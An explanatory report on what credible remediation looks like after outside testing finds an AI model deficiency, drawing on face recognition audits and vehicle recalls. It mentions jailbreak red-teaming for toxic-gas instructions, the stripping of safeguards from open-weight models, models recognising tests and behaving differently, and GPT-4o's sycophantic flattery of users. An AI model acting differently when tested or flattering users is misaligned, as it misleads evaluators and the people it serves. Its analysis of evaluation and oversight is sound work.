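# What a credible remediation plan looks like after an evaluation finds a deficiency in an AI model

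## What it means to fix a deficiency that an outside test has found

Remediation is everything a developer does about a known fault in its product, from the first temporary measure to the check that the repair works. In an AI model, the fault is usually in how the model behaves. It may explain something dangerous, state falsehoods about a real person, or break its own rules when a user words a request cleverly. A fault becomes a *deficiency* once a test has shown it in a stated version of the product and a stated setting. Some tests come from *external evaluators*, meaning government bodies, companies or researchers outside the developer's organisation. The developer still makes the repair and holds most of the information about it, so outsiders often know little more than what the developer announces.

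Suppose a testing company sends version 3.1 of a chat model 200 requests for help making a toxic gas, worded to get around the model's refusals. The model gives usable instructions in response to 24 of them, or 12 percent. The company reports this to the developer, who replies two weeks later that the problem is fixed but gives no details.

The company's work is a form of *red-teaming*, a term that computer security took from military war games, where a "red team" plays the attacker. In AI, it usually means trying one strategy after another to draw unwanted outputs from a model. After a workshop in December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the field had no agreed best practice for red-teaming. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but testers cannot conclude from a failed attack that it has none. CSET stresses that either result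 describes the model only at one point in time and under particular conditions.

A *benchmark* is more rigid. It is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, so anyone can use it to compare two models or two versions of one model. It is weak proof of a repair because its tasks can end up in a model's training data, and the score then rises without a matching change in the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem as data contamination. Developers describe their own safety testing in a *system card*, which they publish with a major release. Because a system card describes the product around its launch, a repair made four months later may never appear in one.

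### Five claims in one word

When the developer in the invented case says it has fixed the deficiency, it could mean that it has designed a fix, that it has deployed the fix, that the fix has reached every affected deployment, that the fix works, or that the fix will last through later versions. The first of these can be true while the other four are false, and each needs its own evidence.

A claim about the design of the fix is the easiest to support. The developer writes down what caused the 24 failures, what its engineers changed, and why the change should remove the cause. An outside engineer can judge whether the reasoning is sound, but at this stage users are no safer than before.

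Evidence that a fix has been deployed includes a version identifier, a date, and some way to confirm that the repaired version is the one answering users. That confirmation is hard to get. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored the public documentation of nine companies that offer access to their own models. All nine use versioned names, but none published a way for outsiders to verify that the model answering a request is the one in its safety documents. The name returned with an answer is only the provider's assertion. The obstacle does not seem to be technical. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a hash, a string computed from its contents, so an evaluator who noted the hash during a test can check later that the same package is running. A developer could also show its deployment logs to the evaluator in private, which a study of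 public documents would not detect.

*Coverage* is the share of affected products or deployments that the fix has reached. Suppose people use version 3.1 in the developer's own app, through its API (the connection by which other companies' software sends requests to the model), and on another firm's cloud service. A list of all three, with the date each was repaired, would be evidence of coverage.

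In practice, such lists can have gaps. In January 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers after an outcry over undressed images of women and children. The standalone Grok app still offered it without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X then announced new curbs, and nine reporters tested Grok again for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, they found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced such pictures in the same volume, but the chatbot still made them.

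*Effectiveness* is how much the fix reduces the fault in the places that have it. Vehicle regulators routinely measure coverage. *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*, a report to Congress by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, defines a recall's completion rate as the percentage of affected vehicles or items of equipment that have received the repair. This rate measures only coverage, so it could be 95 percent even if the repair did nothing.

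In the invented case, suppose the app carries 60 percent of requests, the API 30 percent and the cloud service 10 percent, and the developer installs a filter in the app and the API that cuts the failure rate there from 12 percent to 3 percent. Coverage, measured by traffic, is 90 percent, and effectiveness is 75 percent. If dangerous requests are spread in proportion to traffic, the average failure rate is now 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.9 percent. This is a reduction of 67.5 percent, which equals coverage times effectiveness. That product is a fair summary for accidents, which occur in repaired and unrepaired units alike. It overstates the repair's benefit when the danger comes from people looking for a way in, because they can move to the cloud service, where the failure rate is still 12 percent.

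Evidence that a fix works comes from a *re-test*, a new test of the repaired product for the same fault. Repeating the original 200 requests is a start, but the developer has read the report and may have trained the model on them. A *held-out test* avoids this problem by using material the developer has not seen. *Adaptive testing* is more demanding because the attackers know about the fix and adjust to it, as real attackers would. CSET also suggests testing a version without its protections alongside the protected one, which would help to show whether a low failure rate reflects a good repair or weak attacks. Before the re-test, the parties need an *acceptance criterion*, the result the model must reach for the fix to count. Without one, the developer and the evaluator could reasonably disagree about whether a 3 percent failure rate is a success.

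Unlike a brake hose, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common. A clean re-test may therefore overstate how well the repaired model behaves with ordinary users.

It takes longest to show that a fix lasts through later versions. The evidence is the same kind of re-test on each new version and a record of what changed in between. Developers' public records contain little information on this. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine providers keep public release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them.

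If the evidence is good enough, a named party can record *closure*, the decision that a finding needs no further action. In the invented case, nobody has recorded closure. The developer has sent one word, and the testing company does not know which of the five claims the developer is making.

### Where a repair can go

An AI product is built around a model, whose behaviour comes from a very large set of learned numbers called *weights*. The product also includes filters, standing instructions, connections to other software, and rules about who may use it. A *safeguard* is any protection within or around the model, such as training it to refuse some requests or filtering its answers. A developer can fix a deficiency by changing the weights or any of the other parts, and that choice largely determines how soon the fix is in place and what it leaves unchanged.

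A developer can change the model's weights by training it further on examples of attacks paired with proper refusals (adversarial training), or by trying to suppress a body of knowledge (unlearning). Every copy of the new weights includes the change, whereas a filter outside the model isn't copied with them. But it is uncertain how much of the problem retraining will fix. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, and that attackers keep finding new ones; unlearning can be fragile and can unintentionally damage other abilities. Removing harmful material from the original training data is more thorough, but it requires training a new model and doesn't fix the one already in use.

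A filter is a separate program that screens what goes into the model or comes out. A developer can add one without retraining the model and adjust it as new attacks appear. The model itself is unchanged, so an attack that gets past the filter can still produce the harmful answer. A filter also protects only the access routes where it is applied. Abraham and Bucknall note, for example, that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. The same model can therefore behave differently depending on which service a customer uses.

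Changing the model's instructions is faster still. Most chat products put a *system prompt*, a standing set of instructions, before whatever the user writes. Rewriting it can change the model's behavior within hours, but it doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge, and customers who build on the API may use different instructions. If a model can act as well as talk, its permissions can also be restricted. Taking away its ability to send email or run code limits the damage a fault can do, but also prevents it from doing tasks that need those tools.

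OpenAI made changes in several of these places in April 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT markedly *sycophantic*, or inclined to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company noticed the fault from user feedback and its own monitoring, not from an external evaluator's report. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was an *interim measure*, a temporary step that limits harm until the fix is ready. Restoring the previous version worked because that version lacked the fault; it would not have fixed a weakness that both versions shared. For the slower work that remained, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to training and additional guardrails. The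 company also committed to adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, which until then had none.

Restricting access to the product, whether by requiring payment, checking identity or closing abusers' accounts, can reduce misuse quickly. But it doesn't fix the fault, so people who still have access can do the same harm to anyone they target.

Withdrawing a model is the most complete remedy when only its developer runs it. If other companies also host the model, they may keep offering it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found Amazon's cloud service listing it until September 10, 143 days later. That was an ordinary retirement, but a withdrawal over a dangerous fault could leave the same gap. Lacsina reports in *Google AI model Gemma pulled after false rape claims* that Google removed its Gemma models from AI Studio after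 a US senator complained that Gemma had invented sexual misconduct allegations against her, but developers could still reach the model through the API. Withdrawal also cannot take back instructions that a user has already copied.

Gemma is also an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, so withdrawing it is largely ineffective. Once people have saved the weights on their own machines, the developer cannot shut the model off or force an update. Download sites can delete their copies, which puts off casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined ones can find the files elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version, but people may not adopt it. A filter does not help much, because whoever runs the model can trivially disable outside safeguards, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes. Further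 training can also remove the safeguards inside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have deliberately retrained to disable safeguards. The developer therefore cannot promise that a repair will reach every copy and, because copies are hard to track, cannot say how many it has missed.

### Four fields that follow up on findings

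Other industries have longer experience checking whether someone acted on a finding. In face recognition, developers voluntarily submit algorithms to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests them on photographs the developers have not seen and publishes the error rates. NIST cannot order developers to improve their algorithms. A developer that wants a better result submits a new algorithm, and NIST tests that one too.

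Both manufacturers and government investigators find vehicle defects. The manufacturer must then notify owners and repair the fault for free, and the regulator monitors the recall, as NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* explains.

Drug manufacturers run the studies of their drugs, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges them. If questions remain after approval, the FDA can require or request more studies, and its *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* describes a yearly public report on their progress against the original schedule. This is a looser parallel with AI, because the problem to be remedied is often a gap in knowledge rather than a fault that a test has shown.

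AI red-teaming has the least settled arrangements. Testers include company staff, invited outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute, and anyone else with an account. According to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, April 2025), people who found a flaw tended to keep quiet, email a single company or post on social media, because AI lacked the reporting channels and legal protection that software security had built up. The developer decides whether to act, unless a law or its own policy binds it. Checking the fix often falls to the original tester, who may need the developer's permission because six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly extend to it.

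A brake hose or a tablet stays the same after testing (cars that take software updates are a partial exception), but the developer of a hosted model can alter it any week without changing its name, which limits every comparison among these fields. How often developers do this is partly known. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes from outside by sending the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services and recording the probabilities that each model gave to its possible next words. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something has changed.

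Over more than four months, the method flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, which is far from weekly. It flagged none in the 19 OpenAI services, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. But the method works only where a service discloses the probabilities, and it could miss a new filter aimed at dangerous requests, which would probably not change the answer to "x". An evaluator therefore has to guard against the possibility of weekly changes, even though the method did not find them to be typical, and needs to record the date and version with each re-test result.

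### What different kinds of evidence can show

Repeated tests can show whether an error rate fell from one version to the next, if the test stayed the same, but they rarely show why. Repair counts show how widely a repair was carried out. Field records, such as crashes and complaints after a repair, come closer to showing whether it works in real use, but they depend on people reporting problems. A study register shows whether and when a company delivered the work it promised, but not how well that work answered the question.

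Case reports from developers and testers can show that a particular fix failed or held under a particular attack. They are poor evidence of how often fixes hold, because someone chose which cases to publish. Experiments can isolate the effect of a repair by attacking the same model with and without it, though usually in simpler conditions than a commercial product's. Laws, standards and company policies show who has a duty to act after a finding and who may check, but only the other records can show whether anyone met that duty.

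## Face recognition: the same test run again

Outsiders were testing commercial face recognition, publishing its faults and testing it again well before chat models were in wide use. The software does several jobs that are easy to confuse. *Gender classification* labels a face as male or female. *Verification* checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. *Identification* searches a database for the faces most like the one in a photograph, and when police use it, an error can send them to the wrong person's home.

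### Gender Shades and its repeat

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. For *Gender Shades* (2018), they collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, graded each face by skin type, and ran the portraits through each company's online service. The classifiers misclassified at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate over all the portraits was about 6 percent, so a single average would have hidden most of the problem.

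Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They used the same portraits and the software versions then on sale, and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
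| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4% |

The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women. IBM's errors fell from about 94 women to 46, a far larger drop than chance would explain. Microsoft's 1.5 percent is about four women and Megvii's 4.1 percent about eleven, so the order of those two could be due to chance.

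IBM had also tested its new version itself, on a similar set of portraits, and announced an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured a rate nearly five times as high. Differences in the images or settings may explain the gap, but a customer who had only IBM's announcement would have thought the repair much more complete than the outside re-test showed.

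The timing suggests that the publicity helped bring about the improvement. All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and they improved most on the group that the study had singled out. The two unnamed companies had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

But nobody had run the portraits through Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so both companies might have been improving just as fast as the other three from a worse start. A first round that covered all five companies would have made the comparison much stronger. Five companies is also a small sample, Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose at random which ones to name, and the technology was advancing quickly everywhere. Even if the study prompted the repairs, publicity may not have been the reason, because the researchers sent the companies their results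 before publication.

### NIST's continuing tests

NIST accepts submissions continuously. A developer sends in a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers against unreleased visa portraits, border-crossing pictures and police mugshots. The developer can submit a new version every few months. NIST re-tests it on held-out images and publishes the new results beside the old ones.

Face recognition programs give each pair of faces a similarity score and report a match if the score is above a *threshold*. Raising the threshold reduces wrong matches but makes the program miss more correct ones. For verification, the *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that the program accepts as matches. For identification, the *false positive identification rate* is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one candidate.

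The false positive identification rate depends on the false match rate and the size of the database. If the false match rate is *f*, the database holds *N* faces and the comparisons are independent, the false positive identification rate is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With 19 million faces, keeping that rate to 1 percent would require a false match rate of about one in 1.9 billion. This is only a rough guide, because real comparisons are not independent. But it shows why a program that works well for unlocking phones may still produce many false leads in a national police search.

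Most of NIST's early reports did not focus on differences among groups of people. *Gender Shades* helped prompt a large study of those differences, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. For that study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while miss rates differed much less. In verification, false positive rates were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. Women had more false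 positives than men.

Results varied widely among developers, and a few identification algorithms showed no measurable difference in false positives. Large gaps were therefore avoidable, even in 2019.

Later NIST results show improvement by one supplier, the German company Cognitec. Biometric Update reported that the false match rate for its worst group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9 percent to 0.5 percent between a 2018 update and a 2024 submission. The new rate is still high, at one wrong match in 200 comparisons.

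Relative gaps remain very large. With the best system of March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the Federation of American Scientists for this figure. The figure does not show that the gap has grown since 2019, because narrower groups produce more extreme ratios, and so does any improvement in the best-served group. The practical effect depends on the underlying rates. If the men's rate is one in a million, the women's is about one in 2,800, but if the men's is one in 10,000, the women's is about one in 28.

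### The Police National Database

The NIST record describes what developers can supply, but a customer may be using software that is years older. This happened with the Police National Database, which forces across the UK use to search about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits an image, such as a still from a security camera, and the software returns possible matches. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigator. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software.

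The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, carried out that test on Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the version in the database. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the test with police bodies. Some of the dates below come from *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister (Jones, 2026). Others come from internal police documents that the journalists Wilding and Boffey obtained and described in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an article for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

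| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The database receives a new Cognitec search algorithm. | Wilding and Boffey |
| 2022 | Home Office tests find seven times as many correct matches as before, but more false positives for women than for men and uneven results across racial groups. | Wilding and Boffey |
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office commissions independent testing. | Home Office |
| March 2024 | NPL shares initial findings of possible bias with the Home Office. | Jones |
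| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias. Their national council then orders a higher match threshold, and reverses the order the following month. | Wilding and Boffey |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers first learn of the bias. | Jones |
| April 2025 | NPL delivers its final report, which it updates for publication in October. | Jones |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the results, 21 months after receiving the first findings. | Home Office |

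At one of the lower threshold settings, NPL measured a false positive identification rate of 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would return somebody else 4 times if the subjects were white, 400 times if they were Asian and 550 times if they were Black. The false positives were concentrated among women, with a rate of 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men.

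The Home Office described the results in milder terms. It wrote that, at the setting police used, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also reported that when the right person was in the database, the software returned them in more than 99 percent of searches.

### The argument over the threshold

The higher threshold was an interim measure. According to the police documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, it significantly reduced the bias by race, age and gender. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

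At 25,000 searches a month, this means the number returning a possible match fell from about 14,000 to 3,500. The police argue that some of the lost 10,500 would have identified real suspects, including dangerous ones. Because officers check every result and need other evidence before acting, they would rather have to reject wrong matches than miss a suspect. This is a reasonable argument for an investigative tool, and as of November 2025 the police documents recorded no reports from forces of wrongful arrests from these searches.

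Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied in the same article that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police time. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said in its statement, APCC (2025), that the lack of known harm was due more to luck than to design. If forces don't keep good records of wrong matches, a lack of reported arrests from them is weak evidence that none occurred.

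The dispute depends on how many of the lost results were correct, and the Home Office's summary does not give a figure for correct matches at the higher threshold. Figures from Scotland suggest that a possible match is often of little use. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland recorded 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2 percent. That total combines the Police National Database with a database of child abuse images, and officers may not have recorded every success. But if the rate in England and Wales is close to 2 percent, most of the possible matches that forces lost would not have produced a positive match.

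Going straight back to the old threshold restored both the leads and the bias. The police chiefs could instead have tried an intermediate threshold, or kept the higher one for routine cases and allowed a lower one for serious crimes with a second reviewer. Either choice would have produced evidence about the trade-off between leads and bias.

### What police use now

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, a French company. NPL tested it too, and a second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that it can be highly accurate at settings with no significant demographic variation. The Home Office had not yet chosen the operating settings when it published the summary.

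In statistics, "no significant variation" means that the test did not detect a difference larger than chance could produce. It does not prove that the difference is zero, and how small a difference a test can detect depends on the number of searches. Suppose testers run 1,000 searches for people from one group who are not in the database and see no false positives. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, more than seven times the 0.04 percent that NPL measured for white subjects with the old software.

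Official descriptions of the result became less careful. In December 2025 the Home Office wrote that settings without significant variation existed. By November 2026 it was describing the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already asked the Home Secretary whether police had to use the settings without significant bias or could choose others. Its letter, *Facial recognition technology* (2026), also asked whether the old algorithm was still in use outside the pilot of the new one, and how many people police had arrested after a wrong identification. The committee requested answers by 13 April.

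As of November 2026, the old Cognitec software still appears to be in general use. The Home Office had expected the replacement to become operational in 2026, but announced in November that forces will be able to roll it out "from next year". General use of the replacement will therefore begin, at the earliest, nearly three years after NPL's first findings.

The current threshold is harder to establish, because the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to disclose it when Wilding and Boffey asked in December 2025. In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, published an inspection of these searches. It counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 percent returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. That total may include some searches of other databases, but it is close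 to the 300,000 a year that the Home Office's monthly figure implies. A 74 percent return rate is hard to reconcile with the higher threshold, under which only 14 percent of searches returned anything. Police probably used the old setting, or an even looser one, that year.

The inspectors also examined how officers check the software's matches. According to CaraComp's summary, they found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without checking enough, and that forces did not always record their searches. They also confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. These findings considerably weaken the police argument for the lower threshold, which depends on officers reliably catching the software's mistakes. Earlier in the year, the human rights group Liberty had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that men from ethnic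 minorities were allegedly wrongly arrested after face recognition errors, one of them after NPL's report came out.

### A missed upgrade, a reversed measure and an uninformed regulator

Three things went wrong in the police case, and preventing each would have required something different, though people often describe the case as a single failure to fix a biased algorithm.

One was a failure to install newer software. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached 5.9 by the time NPL's results came out. The company told Biometric Update that its upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias, and that it had completely replaced the component that finds faces in an image. In recall terms, a possible repair existed but had not been applied to this database.

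It is less certain whether version 5.9 would have solved the problem. Cognitec says the algorithm it sent to NIST in 2024 falls between those in versions 5.5 and 5.9, so the NIST results don't apply exactly to either version. An upgrade would have needed its own test on police images, at the threshold police intended to use.

The companies in *Gender Shades* had an easier task because they ran their classifiers as online services and could release a new version without waiting for each customer to install it. A police database runs whichever version its operator has installed. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it before dropping it in 2025. Biometric Update suggests that suppliers or regulators could require contracts to limit how long a customer may use a version.

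Reversing the threshold increase was a different kind of failure, because the police chiefs already had a measure that reduced the bias and chose to withdraw it. They seem to have had no acceptance criterion that balanced false positives against useful leads, and the complaints about the measure came from the forces that used the tool. Outsiders did not learn of the decision when the test results came out. In December 2025 the Home Office wrote that it and the police had acted on the findings, and listed the new algorithm, reissued training and updated impact assessments, but it did not mention that police had raised the threshold and lowered it again. The public learned that from journalists about a week later.

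Finally, nobody told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, about the bias until the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. If the ICO had known in autumn 2024, it could have asked the police chiefs to justify the reversal while they were making it. Meanwhile, the police inspectorate recommended in April 2025 that forces use the technology more, and the chiefs' council welcomed the advice, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

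The government now plans to require independent bias testing of police face recognition and to create a watchdog that can seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules. The Home Office announcement does not specify how soon police must act on a bad result or whom they must tell. A testing requirement alone would have changed little here, because NPL tested the software and found the fault.

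### What repeating a test can measure

Repeating a test is most informative when only the product has changed. Raji and Buolamwini came close by reusing their portraits a year later. The Home Office described the method and images in NPL's tests of the old and new police algorithms as "similar, but not identical". Differences between the tests could therefore explain a small change in results, but almost certainly not a hundredfold difference in false positives.

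The threshold must also stay the same, or the testers must report results at several thresholds. The police database ran the same Cognitec version before, during and after the reversal, yet its false positives changed each time. A certificate for "version 5.5" would have been equally valid throughout, but a member of the public could have learned very little from it about the risk of a wrong match.

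Developers can also tune a product to a test they know. After *Gender Shades*, the companies knew which official portraits of politicians the researchers had used, and such portraits are easy to find. They might have trained on those portraits, or on others like them, and improved less on ordinary snapshots. There is no direct evidence that they did, but the repeat audit cannot rule it out because it used no new faces. Public trackers of AI model behaviour have the same weakness if developers can see the questions.

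A developer that tries many versions can benefit from luck even if it never trains on the test. Suppose ten versions each have a true error rate of 5 percent and make their errors independently. On 271 faces, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 271), or about 1.3 percentage points, and the best of the ten would on average show an error rate of about 3 percent. On a million faces, it would show about 4.97 percent. Luck therefore has little effect on results from NIST's large collections, and developers can't train directly on the images because NIST hides them. A developer can still learn from its scores which *kinds* of photograph NIST uses and concentrate on those.

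This matters because police photographs are often much worse than NIST's. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) limits its finding of high accuracy to cases where the reference picture is good and the person cooperates with the camera, unlike a suspect filmed by a shop's security camera. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the US Commission on Civil Rights (*Written Statement of Katie Kinsey*) that nobody had tested face recognition under real conditions for law enforcement use. NPL's work for the Home Office is closer to police practice than NIST's, but it measures only what the software returns, not what officers do next. Finding out how often a wrong match leads to a wrongful arrest would require following a sample of real searches from the first photograph to the end of the investigation. The gaps that inspectors found in forces'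 records would make that difficult.

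## Vehicle recalls: repair counts and what happened after software fixes

In the UK police case, newer software existed, but nobody had to install it or tell the public that it hadn't been installed. US vehicle law addresses that problem by requiring manufacturers to report every quarter how many recalled vehicles have been repaired. These reports contain almost no information about whether the repairs work. Software updates have made that gap easier to see, because a company can now send a repair to most of two million cars within a few months, before anyone knows whether it prevents crashes.

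### From defect report to recall query

A recall begins when a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not meet a federal safety standard. Sometimes NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation is already looking into the problem. The office usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, in which its staff test vehicles and study crashes.

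A manufacturer has five working days to send NHTSA a defect report after determining that a defect exists. In the report, it identifies the affected vehicles, estimates what share of them have the defect, and describes the fault and the danger. It also gives a dated account of how it reached its decision and a plan for the free repair, which the law calls the *remedy*. The deadline leaves manufacturers some leeway because the five days normally start when the manufacturer itself decides there is a defect, but NHTSA can argue that a company should have decided sooner. It fined General Motors $35 million in 2014 for reporting faulty ignition switches too late.

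The manufacturer must then write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of filing the defect report. If the remedy isn't ready, the manufacturer sends an interim notice, then a second letter when owners can book the repair. It reports its progress to NHTSA for eight consecutive quarters, and then once a year for three years, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025).

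This routine does not require the manufacturer to show that the repair works. The form Tesla completed for one recall, published as NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), has columns for vehicles recalled, repaired, unreachable, and scrapped, stolen or exported, but none for repaired vehicles in which the fault came back.

If NHTSA doubts a remedy, it can open a *recall query*, an investigation into whether the remedy is adequate. Its staff collect reports of incidents in repaired vehicles, ask the manufacturer for data, and may test some vehicles themselves. A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening one doesn't mean the remedy has failed. NHTSA can hardly examine every remedy this closely. In 2024 it processed 1,073 recalls covering more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment.

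### How many vehicles get the repair

In vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, an average of 65.8 percent of the recalled vehicles got the repair, according to NHTSA's newest report, from April 2026. NHTSA calculates this average from recalls with at least five quarters of progress reports, so the figure leaves out most of the repairs that owners put off for longer.

The formula is:

completion rate = vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

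Vehicles counted as "repaired" include those that a dealer inspected and found not to need the repair, and those that went back into the manufacturer's stock. NHTSA weights its average completion rates by the number of vehicles in each recall. In 2020, for example, Fiat Chrysler completed 100 percent of a recall of about 700 vehicles and 86 percent of a recall of about 3,000. The simple average is 93 percent, but the weighted average is 89 percent.

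Subtracting unreachable vehicles from the total can greatly raise the completion rate. In the recalls of Takata airbags, the largest in US history, up to 30 percent of vehicles were counted as unreachable. Suppose a manufacturer recalls 100,000 cars, repairs 56,000 and subtracts 30,000 as unreachable. Its completion rate is 80 percent. If half of the subtracted cars are still on the road, the correct rate is about 66 percent. NHTSA acknowledges that it cannot verify the repairs or the deductions that manufacturers report.

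NHTSA analysed 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks from 2010 to 2022 to find out what predicts a low repair rate. The strongest predictors were the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, the manufacturer, and how long owners waited for a remedy.

Vehicle age is the strongest of these factors. In recalls from 2018 to 2022 where the oldest vehicle was at most three years old, owners had 84 percent of the vehicles repaired. NHTSA's table gives 34 percent for ages four to nine and 63 percent for ages ten and over, but these two figures are probably swapped, because the figures for individual model years and NHTSA's own text both show lower repair rates for older vehicles.

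Completion rates are also lower when the remedy is delayed. The rate was roughly 80 percent when manufacturers told owners within 60 days that a remedy was available, and roughly 50 percent when owners waited a year or more. Some owners may lose interest after a dealer turns them away. But the Takata recalls involved old cars as well as a parts shortage, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

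Differences among manufacturers are harder to interpret. Subaru's repair completion rate averaged more than 80 percent for 2018 to 2022 and BMW's averaged 49 percent, but NHTSA warns against concluding that one company performed better than another. The rates depend heavily on each company's mix of recalls. Mercedes-Benz, for example, completed only 12 percent of repairs in its Takata airbag recalls but 70 percent in its other recalls.

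NHTSA used the three factors to build a statistical model, which came within ten percentage points of the actual rate for 61 percent of the recalls. The model leaves a lot unexplained, and NHTSA has no data on owners' incomes, where they live or how dangerous they think a defect is. Manufacturers report only one total for each recall, so NHTSA cannot see whether a company has repaired most of its newer cars and almost none of its old ones.

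Part of the problem is finding the owners. According to NHTSA, up to 30 percent of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls change owner or address every year. One manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with outstanding recalls might not be getting its letters. In a door-to-door trial, nearly half of the registration details were wrong. Federal law bans dealers from selling new cars with outstanding recalls, but the ban does not cover used cars. NHTSA also cannot force an owner to accept a repair.

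By contrast, a company that operates its own fleet or runs its own AI model can update every copy it controls. It can then report that almost every copy received the fix, even if the fault remains.

### Tesla's Autopilot: two million updated cars

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering, but the driver must keep watching the road. During an investigation, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, stating that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update intended to improve those controls and show drivers more clearly which functions were on.

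The update spread far faster than an ordinary repair, as Tesla's quarterly reports to NHTSA show.

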